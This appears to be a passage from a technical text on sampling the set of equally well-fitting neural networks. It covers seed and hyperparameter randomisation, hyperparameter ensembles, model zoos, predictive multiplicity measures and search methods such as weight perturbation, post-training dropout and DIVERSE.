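Some choices that matter never vary with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues studied linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually group them and use a standard rule to choose one representative from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models with different representatives. All did about equally well on British patients, but their performance on other patients varied far more and was only weakly correlated with their performance on British patients (the rank correlation was 0.135). Retraining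 with the standard representatives would never have revealed this variation.

Disagreement between seeds is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement. If two runs fit the data but label an input differently, the data don't determine that label. If 50 runs all agree, we can be 95% confident that the training procedure gives a different answer less than about 6% of the time. But as the least-squares model that starts from zero shows, their agreement doesn't tell us how much of the version space gives a different answer. D'Amour and colleagues call a set of retrained models a "conservative indicator" of what the pipeline leaves open.

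How much this matters depends on what we want to measure. In the well-tested image tasks, seed variation is wide enough to identify doubtful predictions on ordinary inputs, since the networks' disagreement roughly matches their error. It also shows that a trained network's particular mistakes are partly due to chance. It is too narrow to estimate the range of behaviour on shifted inputs, because all the runs share the same augmentations, regularisation and optimiser, which influence what a network does where the data don't determine its behaviour. More seeds won't help us estimate volumes, typical weights or the accuracy of a typical fitting network, because they describe the training procedure more precisely rather than the version space.

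Bethard found that 24 of 85 sampled papers on language processing compared models by varying only the seed. He describes this as taking "a small biased slice" of the networks that an architecture can produce, and advises varying the other training settings as well when comparing architectures.

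## Randomising hyperparameters

Retraining with new seeds shows how much the results vary under one set of hyperparameters, which are the numbers and options that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, batch size and strength of weight decay. Randomising the hyperparameters as well is meant to reach parts of the version space that any single set would rarely or never find.

Researchers have mostly used this method for other purposes, such as finding settings that work well or building ensembles. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) come closer to the aim of uniform sampling. They say that listing the whole Rashomon set of a deep network is infeasible, and describe retraining with different seeds, hyperparameters or augmentations as one way to approximate it. They consider this a global form of exploration, but say it takes a lot of computing and doesn't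 always produce models that perform equally well. However, they aim to list the set, which is a different problem from drawing its members with known probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Fix the family of networks and the test for fitting the data, such as "every training label is right" or "the training loss is below 0.01".
2. Choose a range and a distribution for each setting, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, scale of the starting weights and optimiser.
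3. For each run, draw all the settings at random and draw a fresh seed.
4. Train until the network passes the test or reaches a fixed limit on the number of steps.
5. Discard the networks that don't fit, but keep a record of their settings.
6. If you want a varied collection, remove near-duplicates, such as a network that disagrees with one you already have on less than 1% of unlabelled inputs.
7. Report the ranges, the number of runs and the share you discarded.

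For settings that can vary by several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to draw the logarithm uniformly. If we draw a learning rate uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of the draws are above 0.01. If we draw its logarithm uniformly instead, a third of the draws fall in each of the ranges 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01, and 0.01 to 0.1. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes independent draws of this kind as typical.

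Random draws also cover each setting better than a grid does. If nine runs vary the learning rate and one other setting, a three-by-three grid tries only three learning rates, while random draws try nine. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) credits this argument to Bergstra and Bengio, who showed in 2012 that random search often beats grid search when only a few settings matter.

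A recent example is *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), which aims to predict early in training whether a run will succeed. It samples the learning rate and weight decay on a log scale, picks the batch size from a few powers of two, and randomly turns batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) on or off. The ranges deliberately include learning rates that make training break down, and a second round of runs focuses on settings near the boundary between success and failure. This focus is sensible for predicting failures, but a sample of fitting networks collected this way would contain too many from settings that barely work.

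Removing near-duplicates preserves which behaviours are possible but discards how often each one occurs. If 70 of 100 fitting networks compute function A and 30 compute function B, the collection shrinks to one copy of each.

### How the settings steer training

**Learning rate.** The earlier two-weight network $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$, with the training example $x = 1$ and label 1, has loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. The settings $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both fit exactly and compute the same function. At a solution, the loss has its greatest curvature, $a^2 + b^2$, in one direction. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies a small displacement in that direction by $1 - \eta(a^2 + b^2)$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.8 at $(1, 1)$, so the displacement shrinks. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is about −9, so the displacement grows and training can't settle there.

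In this example, the learning rate only affects which copy of a function the optimiser finds. In a larger network, some functions may have no reachable copy with low enough curvature, so a high learning rate would prevent the optimiser from finding those functions at all.

**Batch size.** Smaller batches make the gradient noisier. The standard deviation of the noise is about four times as large with batches of 32 as with batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues showed in their digit experiment that batch size affects which of the fitting networks training reaches.

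**Weight decay** favours short weight vectors, but it can stop a network from fitting the data. Suppose the only training input is (1, 1) with label 2, and we add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - 2)^2$. Training ends with both weights equal to $2/(2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the output is about 1.90 instead of 2, so whether we keep this run depends on the tolerance chosen in the first step.

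**Starting scale.** In the same linear model without weight decay, the prediction for the new input (1, 0) varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the starting weights. If we draw $\sigma$ on a log scale between 0.1 and 1, the overall standard deviation is about 0.33. Extending the range to 10 raises it to about 2.3, so the apparent uncertainty is about seven times as large even though the training data and the version space haven't changed.

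**Optimiser.** Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which changes the direction in which the weights move. If a linear model's two weights start at zero and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 5, ordinary gradient descent ends at the weights (1, 2). The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, but Adam removes this difference, so both weights grow equally and end at about (1.67, 1.67). For the input (1, 0), the gradient descent solution predicts 1 and the Adam solution predicts about 1.67.

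### Settings that change the family

Width and depth are also hyperparameters, but changing them changes $\Theta$, the set of allowed weights, and so gives a different family with its own version space. Volumes in a space of 1,000 weights and a space of 2,000 weights have no common unit, so we can't compare them. We could give each architecture a prior probability and sample from the combination, but then the resulting distribution also depends on those probabilities.

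Changing the activation function also changes the family of functions the network can compute, because the same weights compute a different function with tanh than with ReLU. Switching batch normalisation on or off changes the family too. The learning rate, batch size, weight decay, scale of the initial weights and optimiser don't change it. Neither does dropout, provided it is switched off when the trained network makes predictions.

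Published collections often mix the two kinds of setting. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained 13,000 image classifiers with random hyperparameters that included the architecture, and another 3,000 with the architecture fixed. Only the smaller collection could be used to try to explore one version space. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) builds Rashomon sets by drawing hyperparameter combinations at random, without replacement, from a grid. Its main experiments vary the depth of decision trees, and its random forests have from 1 to 45 trees. These choices are reasonable for testing whether equally good models give the same person different predictions, but the resulting models don't come from one family with a fixed number of parameters.

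### The ranges and the filter set the proportions

Suppose that among the runs that fit the data, low learning rates give function A 90% of the time and high ones 30%. If half of the fitting networks come from each group, 60% of all the fitting networks compute A.

Now suppose we start equal numbers of runs in each group, but 80% of the low-rate runs fit and only 40% of the high-rate runs do. Two thirds of the networks we keep then come from low rates, and A's share is

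$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3}{0.8 + 0.4} = 70\%$$

In general, let $p(h)$ be the probability of drawing the settings $h$, $s(h)$ the share of runs with those settings that fit, and $P(f \mid h)$ the share of those fitting runs that compute $f$. The final sample contains $f$ with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{\sum_h p(h)\,s(h)\,P(f \mid h)}{\sum_h p(h)\,s(h)}$$

The ranges we choose determine $p$, and the stopping rule and the fitting test determine $s$. If three quarters of the draws had low learning rates, A's share would be 81%, and if one quarter did, it would be 54%. A's share would stay between 30% and 90% whatever ranges we chose.

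The formula doesn't include A's share of the version space, which could be 5% or 99% in every one of these cases. A setting with no runs in A's basin gives A probability zero, however large the basin is.

In principle we could correct the proportions by weighting each network by its probability under a uniform draw divided by its probability under the mixture. But the first probability is what we wanted to find out. The local volume that Scherlis and Belrose estimate is closer to what we need than a count of training runs, though it covers only the region around one network.

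The discard rate has the same limitation. In the example, 60% of the runs fit. If we added a third group of learning rates so high that no run fits, only 40% would fit, but we would keep the same networks. Eerlings and colleagues describe a similar measure, the Rashomon ratio, as the fraction of candidate models that meet the performance limit. When the candidates come from retraining, this fraction depends on how we chose the settings. They also say that a set built from candidates approaches the full Rashomon set as the number of candidates grows. For retrained networks, this requires training to be able to reach every part of the set, which nobody has shown.

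The discard rate is still worth reporting because it helps other people judge the sample and how much compute it took. If a function makes up 1% of the fitting networks, you need to sample about 300 fitting networks to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 40% of runs fail, you need about 500 training runs to get that many.

### Hyperparameter ensembles

*Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether varying hyperparameters produces more varied predictions than varying the random seed. Its "hyper-deep" ensembles start with 50 or 100 networks from a random search over hyperparameters. A greedy algorithm picks a few, at each step adding the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation data. The researchers then train networks with each chosen setting and several seeds, and the algorithm selects the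 final ensemble from the enlarged pool.

For the smaller networks, they drew the dropout rate between 0.001 and 0.9 and the strength of the weight penalties between 0.001 and 1,000. They kept the learning rate and batch size fixed. For ResNet-20, a deeper image classifier, they varied six weight penalties and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident targets. All these settings leave the family unchanged.

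The table compares hyper-deep ensembles with ensembles whose members all use the best settings from the search and differ only in seed. Disagreement here is the average share of test images on which two members predict different classes, divided by the error rate. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and network | Members | Ensemble accuracy, seeds only and hyper-deep, % | Disagreement divided by error, seeds only and hyper-deep |
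|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 3 | 28.9, 29.1 | 0.57, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 3 | 42.1, 45.2 | 0.69, 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 3 | 88.9, 89.5 | 0.46, 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 3 | 92.0, 92.6 | 0.48, 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 4 | 72.6, 74.2 | 1.18, 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 4 | 93.7, 94.0 | 1.39, 1.45 |

With varied settings, disagreement is higher in every row and the ensembles are slightly more accurate. The increase in disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Wenzel and colleagues may have divided disagreement by the ensemble's error. A more accurate ensemble would then get a higher figure even if its members disagreed no more than before. In that case, two members of the ResNet-20 ensemble on CIFAR-100 disagreed on about 32% of images with seeds only and 34% with varied settings, so about half of the increase in the table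 comes from the lower error.

An ensemble can also be accurate even if its individual members are weak. Wenzel and colleagues built a second, more efficient kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, the ensemble reached 82.0% accuracy, but its members averaged 78.8%, less than the 80.1% of a single tuned network. Weaker members can improve an ensemble if they make different mistakes.

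The greedy algorithm also affects the comparison, because it selects networks that complement each other. The networks it selects probably disagree more than random fitting networks from the same search would. So these results are good evidence that varying the settings can produce useful variety among networks, but little evidence of how much drawing settings at random would add.

### Different solutions or failed runs?

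Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, published about 50,000 trained image classifiers in collections that allow a more direct comparison. Some collections use a single set of hyperparameters with 1,000 seeds. The others vary the initialisation method, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. For MNIST, the grid has 256 combinations, each with ten seeds. The batch size and number of training epochs (passes through the data) stay the same within each collection.

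On MNIST, two networks from the seed-only collection gave the same answer to 88.5% of test images on average. With varied hyperparameters, the figure was 67.7%. This lower agreement may partly reflect failed training rather than greater variety, since average accuracy also fell from 91.1% to 79.9%, and the standard deviation of accuracy rose from 0.9 to 30.7 percentage points. Schürholt and colleagues report that agreement in the varied collections has two peaks, around 10% and 90%. With ten classes, we would expect about 10% agreement if one network in the pair had learned nothing.

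A rough calculation shows how much failed runs could explain. Suppose a share $q$ of the varied networks are right only 10% of the time and the rest are as accurate as the seed-only networks. To get the observed average, $q$ has to be about 14%. Suppose also that two working networks agree on 88.5% of images, as different seeds do, and that every pair with a failed network agrees on 10%. The average agreement would then be

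$$(1 - q)^2 \times 88.5\% + \left(1 - (1 - q)^2\right) \times 10\% \approx 68.3\%$$

The measured value is 67.7%, so failures alone could account for almost the whole drop in agreement. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 33.4% with the smaller of two networks, compared with a measured 33.3%, and 31.8% with the larger, compared with a measured 34.5%. For Fashion-MNIST, the calculation gives about 71%, well above the measured 59.9%. The working networks there may really be more varied, or many of them may have learned only part of the task.

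Schürholt and colleagues wanted a wide range of performance and removed only runs whose weights diverged, so these failures aren't a flaw in their collections. But sampling the version space requires removing every network that doesn't fit the data, which might also remove most of the extra disagreement. Many of these networks have fewer than 3,000 weights and probably couldn't fit the full training sets with any hyperparameters.

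The collections also show why distances between weights are a poor measure of variety. When Schürholt and colleagues used the same ten seeds for every combination, the weights formed clear clusters by initialisation method and activation function. With fresh seeds the clusters disappeared, but average accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

### Nearly equal accuracy

Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, largely avoids the problem of failed runs. He trained 65 networks to classify the perceived gender of faces in UTKFace, a set of photographs labelled by gender, race and age. He compared three learning rates, three batch sizes, two kinds of augmentation, two optimisers and three architectures, each with several seeds. All the networks had test accuracies between 92.05% and 93.17%, but they differed more on other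 measures.

| Accuracy measured on | Best minus worst network, points | Main source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.12 | Seeds and hyperparameters about equally |
| Asian faces only | 3.24 | Seeds |
| FairFace, a different set of photographs | 3.51 | Architecture, then learning rate and batch size |
| Ordinary images, with noise added to the outputs | 5.30 | Hyperparameters |
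| Images altered to fool the network | 5.53 | Architecture |

Changing seeds had the most effect on one group's accuracy and hardly any on accuracy with noisy outputs, which Ganesh uses as a measure related to privacy. So changing hyperparameters can reveal variation that changing seeds does not. But architecture was the main source of variation in two of the five rows, and a study of one version space would have to keep the architecture fixed.

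The gap between the best and worst network is also a noisy measure. It tends to grow with the number of networks and is larger on small test groups. Ganesh reports accuracies from 88.46% to 98.08% for older Asian people. Those percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, which suggests that the best and worst networks differ by about five images. Luck could produce a gap of that size among 65 equally good networks.

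Ganesh then selected only networks that ranked in the top 75%, and later the top 50%, on all four of the special measures. This narrowed the range on a new age group and under a stronger attack, but not on a third set of photographs or with noise added to the inputs. Selecting networks that pass more tests therefore doesn't reduce some kinds of variation, and there is no obvious way to know in advance which ones.

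None of this measures how often two networks disagree on the same image. Heljakka and colleagues came closer to what we need by comparing predictions at equal accuracy, and they found that the learning rate and batch size still mattered.

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) offers limited evidence in the other direction. On a dataset of telescope signals, it compared fixed hyperparameters with hyperparameters tuned afresh, using 500 random trials, for each of 100 combinations of seeds. Test performance varied about as much in both cases. But tuning keeps only the best of the 500 settings, which may be similar every time. Hyperparameter randomisation keeps every setting that fits the data, so we can't infer from this result how much variation it adds.

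### Checks that make the results easier to interpret

Disagreement between networks should be compared at matched accuracy, because their error rates constrain it. Two networks with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ disagree on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of images, since the worse network gets at least that fraction wrong that the better one gets right. They disagree on at most $e_1 + e_2$, since at least one network is wrong whenever they differ. A network with 1% error and one with 10% error therefore disagree on at least 9% of images. Two networks with 5% error each could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on which mistakes they make.

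Matching networks fairly requires one set of labelled images to measure their accuracy and another to measure their disagreement. If the same images are used for both, the filter selects networks that happened to do well on those images, and these networks will also tend to agree on them. Making the filter very tight helps little because, as Jordan found, small differences in accuracy between seeds mostly disappear on new images.

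*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) used a looser limit, discarding networks more than 1% below the mean accuracy, and found similar trends with and without this limit. Its hyperparameter search covered learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and many combinations gave nearly the same test accuracy. But the main experiments varied only the seed, so they don't show whether a loose limit is harmless when the hyperparameters also vary.

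Matching on test accuracy is useful for comparing two methods, but it shouldn't decide which networks belong to the version space, because membership depends only on the training data. Pakman and colleagues found that a typical random fit is less accurate than a trained network, so requiring normal test accuracy could exclude most of the version space.

Repeating the analysis with different hyperparameter ranges can show whether the result depends on them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls it "hyperparameter deception" when the choice of settings to test leads researchers to a wrong conclusion. Ganesh's learning rates, for example, differ by at most a factor of ten, and the hyperparameters might have mattered more, relative to seeds, if he had used a factor of a thousand. A simple check is to split the runs into low and high values of each setting and compute the result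 for each half. In the earlier example, A's share would be 90% in one half and 30% in the other. If the result is the same everywhere, it probably doesn't depend much on the ranges, although all the runs could still share a bias from gradient descent itself.

Separating the effect of the settings from the effect of the seed requires several seeds for each combination of settings. If every run has new settings and a new seed, we can't tell which of them caused a difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses ten seeds for every pair of learning rate and weight decay, but its seeds also change which examples are in the training set. That makes sense for testing whether a finding is robust, but each training set has its own version space, so for our purpose the training set should stay fixed.

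With such a design, the total variance of any measurement $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(y \mid h)\right] + \text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid h]\right)$$

The first part is the average variance between seeds with the same settings $h$, and the second is the variance between the averages for different settings. Suppose $y$ is 1 if a network computes A and 0 otherwise, and equal numbers of fitting networks come from low and high learning rates. The first part is then $(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7)/2 = 0.15$, and the second is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so seeds account for 62.5% of the total variance.

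With only a few seeds per setting, the averages are noisy, which makes the hyperparameter part look too large. In this example, ten seeds would add about 0.015 to it, which we can subtract. *DECoVaC* (2019) analyses such data with a linear mixed model. It compares runs that differ only in seed, and also runs that differ only in settings. It repeats runs with both unchanged to reveal any variation from the hardware or software.

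## Searching directly for fitting networks that disagree

Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application, and the applicant asks whether an equally accurate network would have approved it. One such network is enough to answer yes, even if networks like it make up a tiny part of the version space. Uniform sampling is an inefficient way to find one. If one fitting network in a million approves the loan, we need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. A search aimed at reversing the prediction might succeed in a single run.

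Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue that such alternatives matter in lending law because they put pressure on developers to look for the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models. That model is also an extreme member of the set, so examining a typical member doesn't identify it.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Research on these questions usually allows a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and works with the Rashomon set around a reference model:

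$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \leq L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on some dataset. When $L$ is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, $R_\varepsilon$ is the version space if the reference model gets none wrong and $\varepsilon = 0$.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of how much predictions can vary within this set. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in the set disagrees with it.

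The unit with nine possible weight settings shows the difference. With "always 0" as the reference, the other two functions that fit the training example each differ from it on one of the four possible inputs, (0,1) for one and (1,0) for the other. Ambiguity is therefore 50% and discrepancy is 25%. A unit drawn uniformly from the six fitting settings disagrees with the reference on only 8.3% of inputs on average, because four of the six compute the reference function. If a thousand more settings computed "always 0", that average would fall close to zero, but ambiguity and discrepancy would stay the same.

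Marx and colleagues give an example in which the conflict is as large as it can be. It has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, and opposite corners share a label. No linear classifier gets all four corners right, but four of them each get three right. Any two of these four disagree on 50 points, and for every point, some pair disagrees on its label, so discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%, even with zero tolerance.

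When two models disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so discrepancy on the dataset that defines the set of models is at most $\varepsilon$ plus twice the reference model's error rate. For the version space this bound is zero on the training data, so we have to measure disagreement on other inputs.

Ambiguity and discrepancy don't always rise and fall together. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies versions of them to predicted risks. Of its three datasets, the one on sleep apnea had the lowest discrepancy (1.2%, against 3.6% for mammography and 5.4% for arrests) but the highest ambiguity. The results also changed considerably with the performance measure used to define the set of models, such as the loss or how well a model ranks people by risk.

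### Linear classifiers allow an exact search

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues can compute both measures exactly. To find the ambiguity, they look, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. If its error is within the tolerance, the prediction is ambiguous. The search uses integer programming, which rules out whole groups of classifiers until it has proved that no better one remains. If the search runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds.

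They applied this to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among classifiers at most 1% less accurate than the best one, a single classifier could change the predictions for over 17% of people, and at least one classifier would reverse the prediction for 44% of people.

No efficient method is known for finding general neural networks that fit the data but disagree on an input. Deciding whether some fitting network gives input $x$ the label 1 is the same as deciding whether a network can fit the training set with $(x, 1)$ added. Blum and Rivest showed that this is intractable in the worst case, even for networks of three neurons. The methods below may therefore miss a disagreement that exists.

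### Perturbing the weights

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, start from a trained network and change its weights to alter one prediction:

1. Choose an input and a class.
2. Move the weights a small step in the direction that most increases the network's predicted probability for that class.
3. Repeat until the loss exceeds the tolerance, and keep the last network that was within it.
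4. Return to the original weights and do the same for the next class.

Hsu and Calmon measure the resulting spread using Rashomon Capacity, which equals 1 if all the models give an input the same probabilities, and equals the number of classes if each class gets probability 1 from some model. For a yes-or-no prediction, two models that put the probability of "yes" at 85% and 10% have a capacity of about 1.37, so even a modest value can mean a large disagreement. They prove that, with $c$ classes, at most $c$ models account for an input's whole capacity, even if the set of models is infinite. For a yes-or-no prediction, these are the models with the highest and lowest probability of "yes". It therefore makes sense to look for a few extreme models instead of collecting a large sample.

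They tested the method on predictions of income, reoffending and school mathematics scores, and on CIFAR-10 images. At the same tolerance (0.01, for example), it found more variation than there was among 100 networks trained from different seeds.

The search can still stop too early. Take the earlier linear model with the training input (1, 1), label 2 and loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. The reference weights (1, 1) predict 1 for the new input (1, 0). To raise that prediction, the search increases only $w_1$, because $w_2$ doesn't affect the prediction. With a tolerance of 0.005, it has to stop at $w_1 = 1.1$, where the prediction is 1.1. But an ordinary training run from a random start reached the weights (1.3, 0.7), which fit perfectly and predict 1.3. The weights (3, −1) also fit perfectly and predict 3. A search that lowered $w_2$ to compensate would have found both. Hsu and Calmon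 acknowledge that their method may underestimate the true spread.

It is also slow, because every combination of input and class needs its own search. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, timed it on a small network that predicts whether credit card applications succeed. Perturbation took 10.2 seconds per model, compared with 0.5 seconds for retraining. At that rate, testing both outcomes for all 164 people in the test set would take almost an hour. A set of 10,000 images with ten classes would need 100,000 searches. Checking the decision for a single applicant needs only one search, which would take about ten seconds on this network.

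### Dropout after training

Hsu and colleagues generate variants much faster by adding random noise to a trained network, which requires no further training. They apply dropout after training instead of during it, either setting a random share $p$ of the network's elements to zero or multiplying each element by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. They then keep the variants whose loss is within the tolerance.

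In the same linear model, multiplying both weights by Gaussian noise with $\alpha = 0.005$ gives a variant within the tolerance 68% of the time. The accepted variants predict about 1 for the input (1, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.06. With $\alpha = 1$, the standard deviation rises to about 0.7, but only 5.6% of variants pass. More training examples would add constraints and lower the pass rate further, so strong noise has the same problem as guess and check.

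Hsu and colleagues prove that weak noise usually stays within the tolerance. For least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, uncorrelated inputs of equal scale, and a squared weight length of at most $M$, a variant passes with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{(1 + \lambda)\,\alpha M}{\varepsilon}$$

The noise also moves the weights by an expected squared distance of at most $\alpha M$. The bound guarantees a high pass rate only if this distance is small compared with $\varepsilon$, so the theorem covers only variants close to the original. The theorem doesn't show how much these variants disagree.

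In experiments on six small financial and medical datasets, the dropout variants mostly showed more disagreement than retrained networks at the same tolerance, and weight perturbation found the most. The comparison with retraining may favor dropout, because the reference networks trained for 100 passes through the data and the retrained ones for only 1 to 60. On the credit card data, only 2.7% of the retrained networks (about 16 of 600) came within 0.004 of the reference's loss, compared with 72% of the Gaussian variants. Ambiguity never decreases as we add models, so a method that contributes few models is at a disadvantage.

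The result reversed for larger networks, and retraining found more variety than dropout with both VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Hsu and colleagues explain that training can reach many different solutions in networks of this size, while dropout searches near one solution. Retraining took 485 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and about 66 minutes on CIFAR-100, while Gaussian dropout took 4.1 and 1.3 seconds respectively.

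Filtering out the variants that fail the tolerance is essential. When Hsu and colleagues left out the filter on the credit card data, the variance of the predicted probabilities was about 2 to 113 times as large, depending on the noise setting.

### DIVERSE: an evolutionary search

Random noise doesn't aim for disagreement. DIVERSE, the method of Eerlings and colleagues, does, but it adjusts only a few numbers instead of all the weights. It adds modulation layers to a trained network, which rescale and shift the signal $h$ entering each hidden neuron:

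$$h \rightarrow \gamma(z)\,h + \beta(z), \qquad \gamma(z) = 1 + \tanh(zW_\gamma), \qquad \beta(z) = \tanh(zW_\beta)$$

The matrices $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are random and stay fixed. The search changes only $z$, a list of 2 to 64 numbers that all the modulation layers share. When $z = 0$, every $\gamma$ is 1 and every $\beta$ is 0, so the network is unchanged. In an ordinary layer with thresholds, rescaling each neuron's weights and changing its threshold would have the same effect as the modulation, so these variants belong to the original family of networks.

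An evolution strategy called CMA-ES chooses $z$. It draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The score is

$$F(z) = \text{disagreement}(z) \times e^{-\Delta(z)^2/2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative change in training loss and the disagreement combines changed labels with changed probabilities. A candidate with a disagreement of 5% and $\Delta = \varepsilon$ scores about 0.030. One with a disagreement of 10% and $\Delta = 2\varepsilon$ scores only 0.014, so the search prefers the first. Afterwards, the program discards candidates that fall outside the tolerance on separate validation data and measures the disagreement of the rest on test data.

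Eerlings and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of medical images with two classes. With two numbers in $z$ and a tolerance of 0.05, discrepancy was around 0.6% on MNIST and 9% on each of the other two. Ambiguity was around 1% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on PneumoniaMNIST. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in accuracy.

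The table gives the time needed to produce 640 candidates, including those that fail the tolerance.

| Data and network | Retraining | Dropout | DIVERSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1 h 58 min | 1 min 57 s | 3 min 16 s |
| PneumoniaMNIST, ResNet-50 | 8 h 16 min | 5 min 47 s | 7 min 15 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 12 h 37 min | 6 min 30 s | 8 min 42 s |

DIVERSE was thus between 36 and 87 times as fast as retraining. It beat dropout on every measure of disagreement on CIFAR-10 and on most of them on MNIST. Eerlings and colleagues call its diversity comparable to that of retraining, which seems generous because retraining scored highest in most of their comparisons. DIVERSE scored higher than retraining only on discrepancy, at the looser tolerances on MNIST and the loosest on PneumoniaMNIST. The researchers also chose the best DIVERSE settings separately for each tolerance,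 using the same measures they then reported.

### A failed search proves nothing

With 16 or more numbers in $z$, DIVERSE found no networks within the tolerance on CIFAR-10 or PneumoniaMNIST. Such networks exist, because $z = 0$ gives the reference and sufficiently small changes to $z$ barely affect the loss. Eerlings and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of searching more dimensions in deep networks. The first steps may also have been so large that they skipped over the networks within the tolerance. Even with the smallest initial step size they tried, the first candidates around $z = 0$ change each neuron's multiplier by about 7% when $z$ has two numbers and by about 20% when it has 16.

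Finding a fitting network that approves the loan proves that one exists, since anyone can run the network on the data and confirm that it meets the tolerance. The ambiguity, discrepancy and range of predicted probabilities among the networks found are lower bounds on the values for the whole set of fitting networks.

The scope of the proof depends on the data that define the set. None of these three methods requires a network to classify every training example correctly, and the CIFAR-10 reference network in the dropout study classified only 90.85% of its training images correctly, so it wasn't in the version space. We can count a found network as a member only after checking it on every training example. Whether it will be equally accurate on future data is a separate, statistical question. If a search tries many networks on the same test set, some will meet the tolerance by luck. Eerlings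 and colleagues criticize the dropout study on these grounds, because it selects and evaluates its variants on the same test data.

For large networks, the existence of a disagreement can also be almost trivial. A large enough network can fit any labels, so it can fit the training set plus one new input with whichever label we choose. The ambiguity of its full version space is therefore 100% on unseen inputs. Limiting test loss hardly helps, because reversing one prediction out of 10,000 changes test accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. An ambiguity of 20% on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect the reach of the search more than the Rashomon set. A disagreement is more informative if the networks must also meet a further restriction, such as a bound on their weights or on their distance from a normally trained network.

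### The share of disagreeing networks is not a probability

If 90 of the 100 networks that a search returns would approve the loan, it doesn't follow that 90% of the version space would. The search was designed to find networks that approve it, and running it for longer could return many more near-copies of the same network.

In the earlier network, the adjustable centre $c$ can lie between −2.5 and −1 or between 1 and 4, and the input $x = 2$ gets the label 1 only when $c$ is between 1 and 3. If $c$ is drawn uniformly, the network outputs 0 for this input 56% of the time, which is the correct share of disagreeing networks. A search for disagreement that starts from $c = 2$ would move $c$ past 3 and could then collect any number of networks that output 0, so the share it finds could be close to 100%. Adding weak random noise to $c = 2$ would produce no such networks, giving a share of 0%.

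Eerlings and colleagues plot the share of the networks they found that choose each class for the most contested image in each dataset. A visible bar means that at least one fitting network chooses that class, but the bar's height depends on the search.

The same problem affects any measure that averages over the found networks. If a collection contains too many extreme networks, for example, the variance of its predicted probabilities can be higher than that of the whole set. Hsu and colleagues report this variance, but they say that every estimate from a partial collection is an underestimate. That is true of maximums, such as ambiguity and discrepancy, because adding models can only increase them. The researchers note that the distribution of models in the Rashomon set is still unknown, and one of their proofs assumes a uniform distribution in a ball around the trained network.

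### Searching around several networks

All three methods start from one trained network, so they can miss distant parts of the version space, as estimates of local volume can. With eight numbers in $z$, DIVERSE is also confined to an eight-dimensional surface in a space with millions of dimensions. That surface has zero volume, so even a uniform sample of $z$ wouldn't be uniform over the weights.

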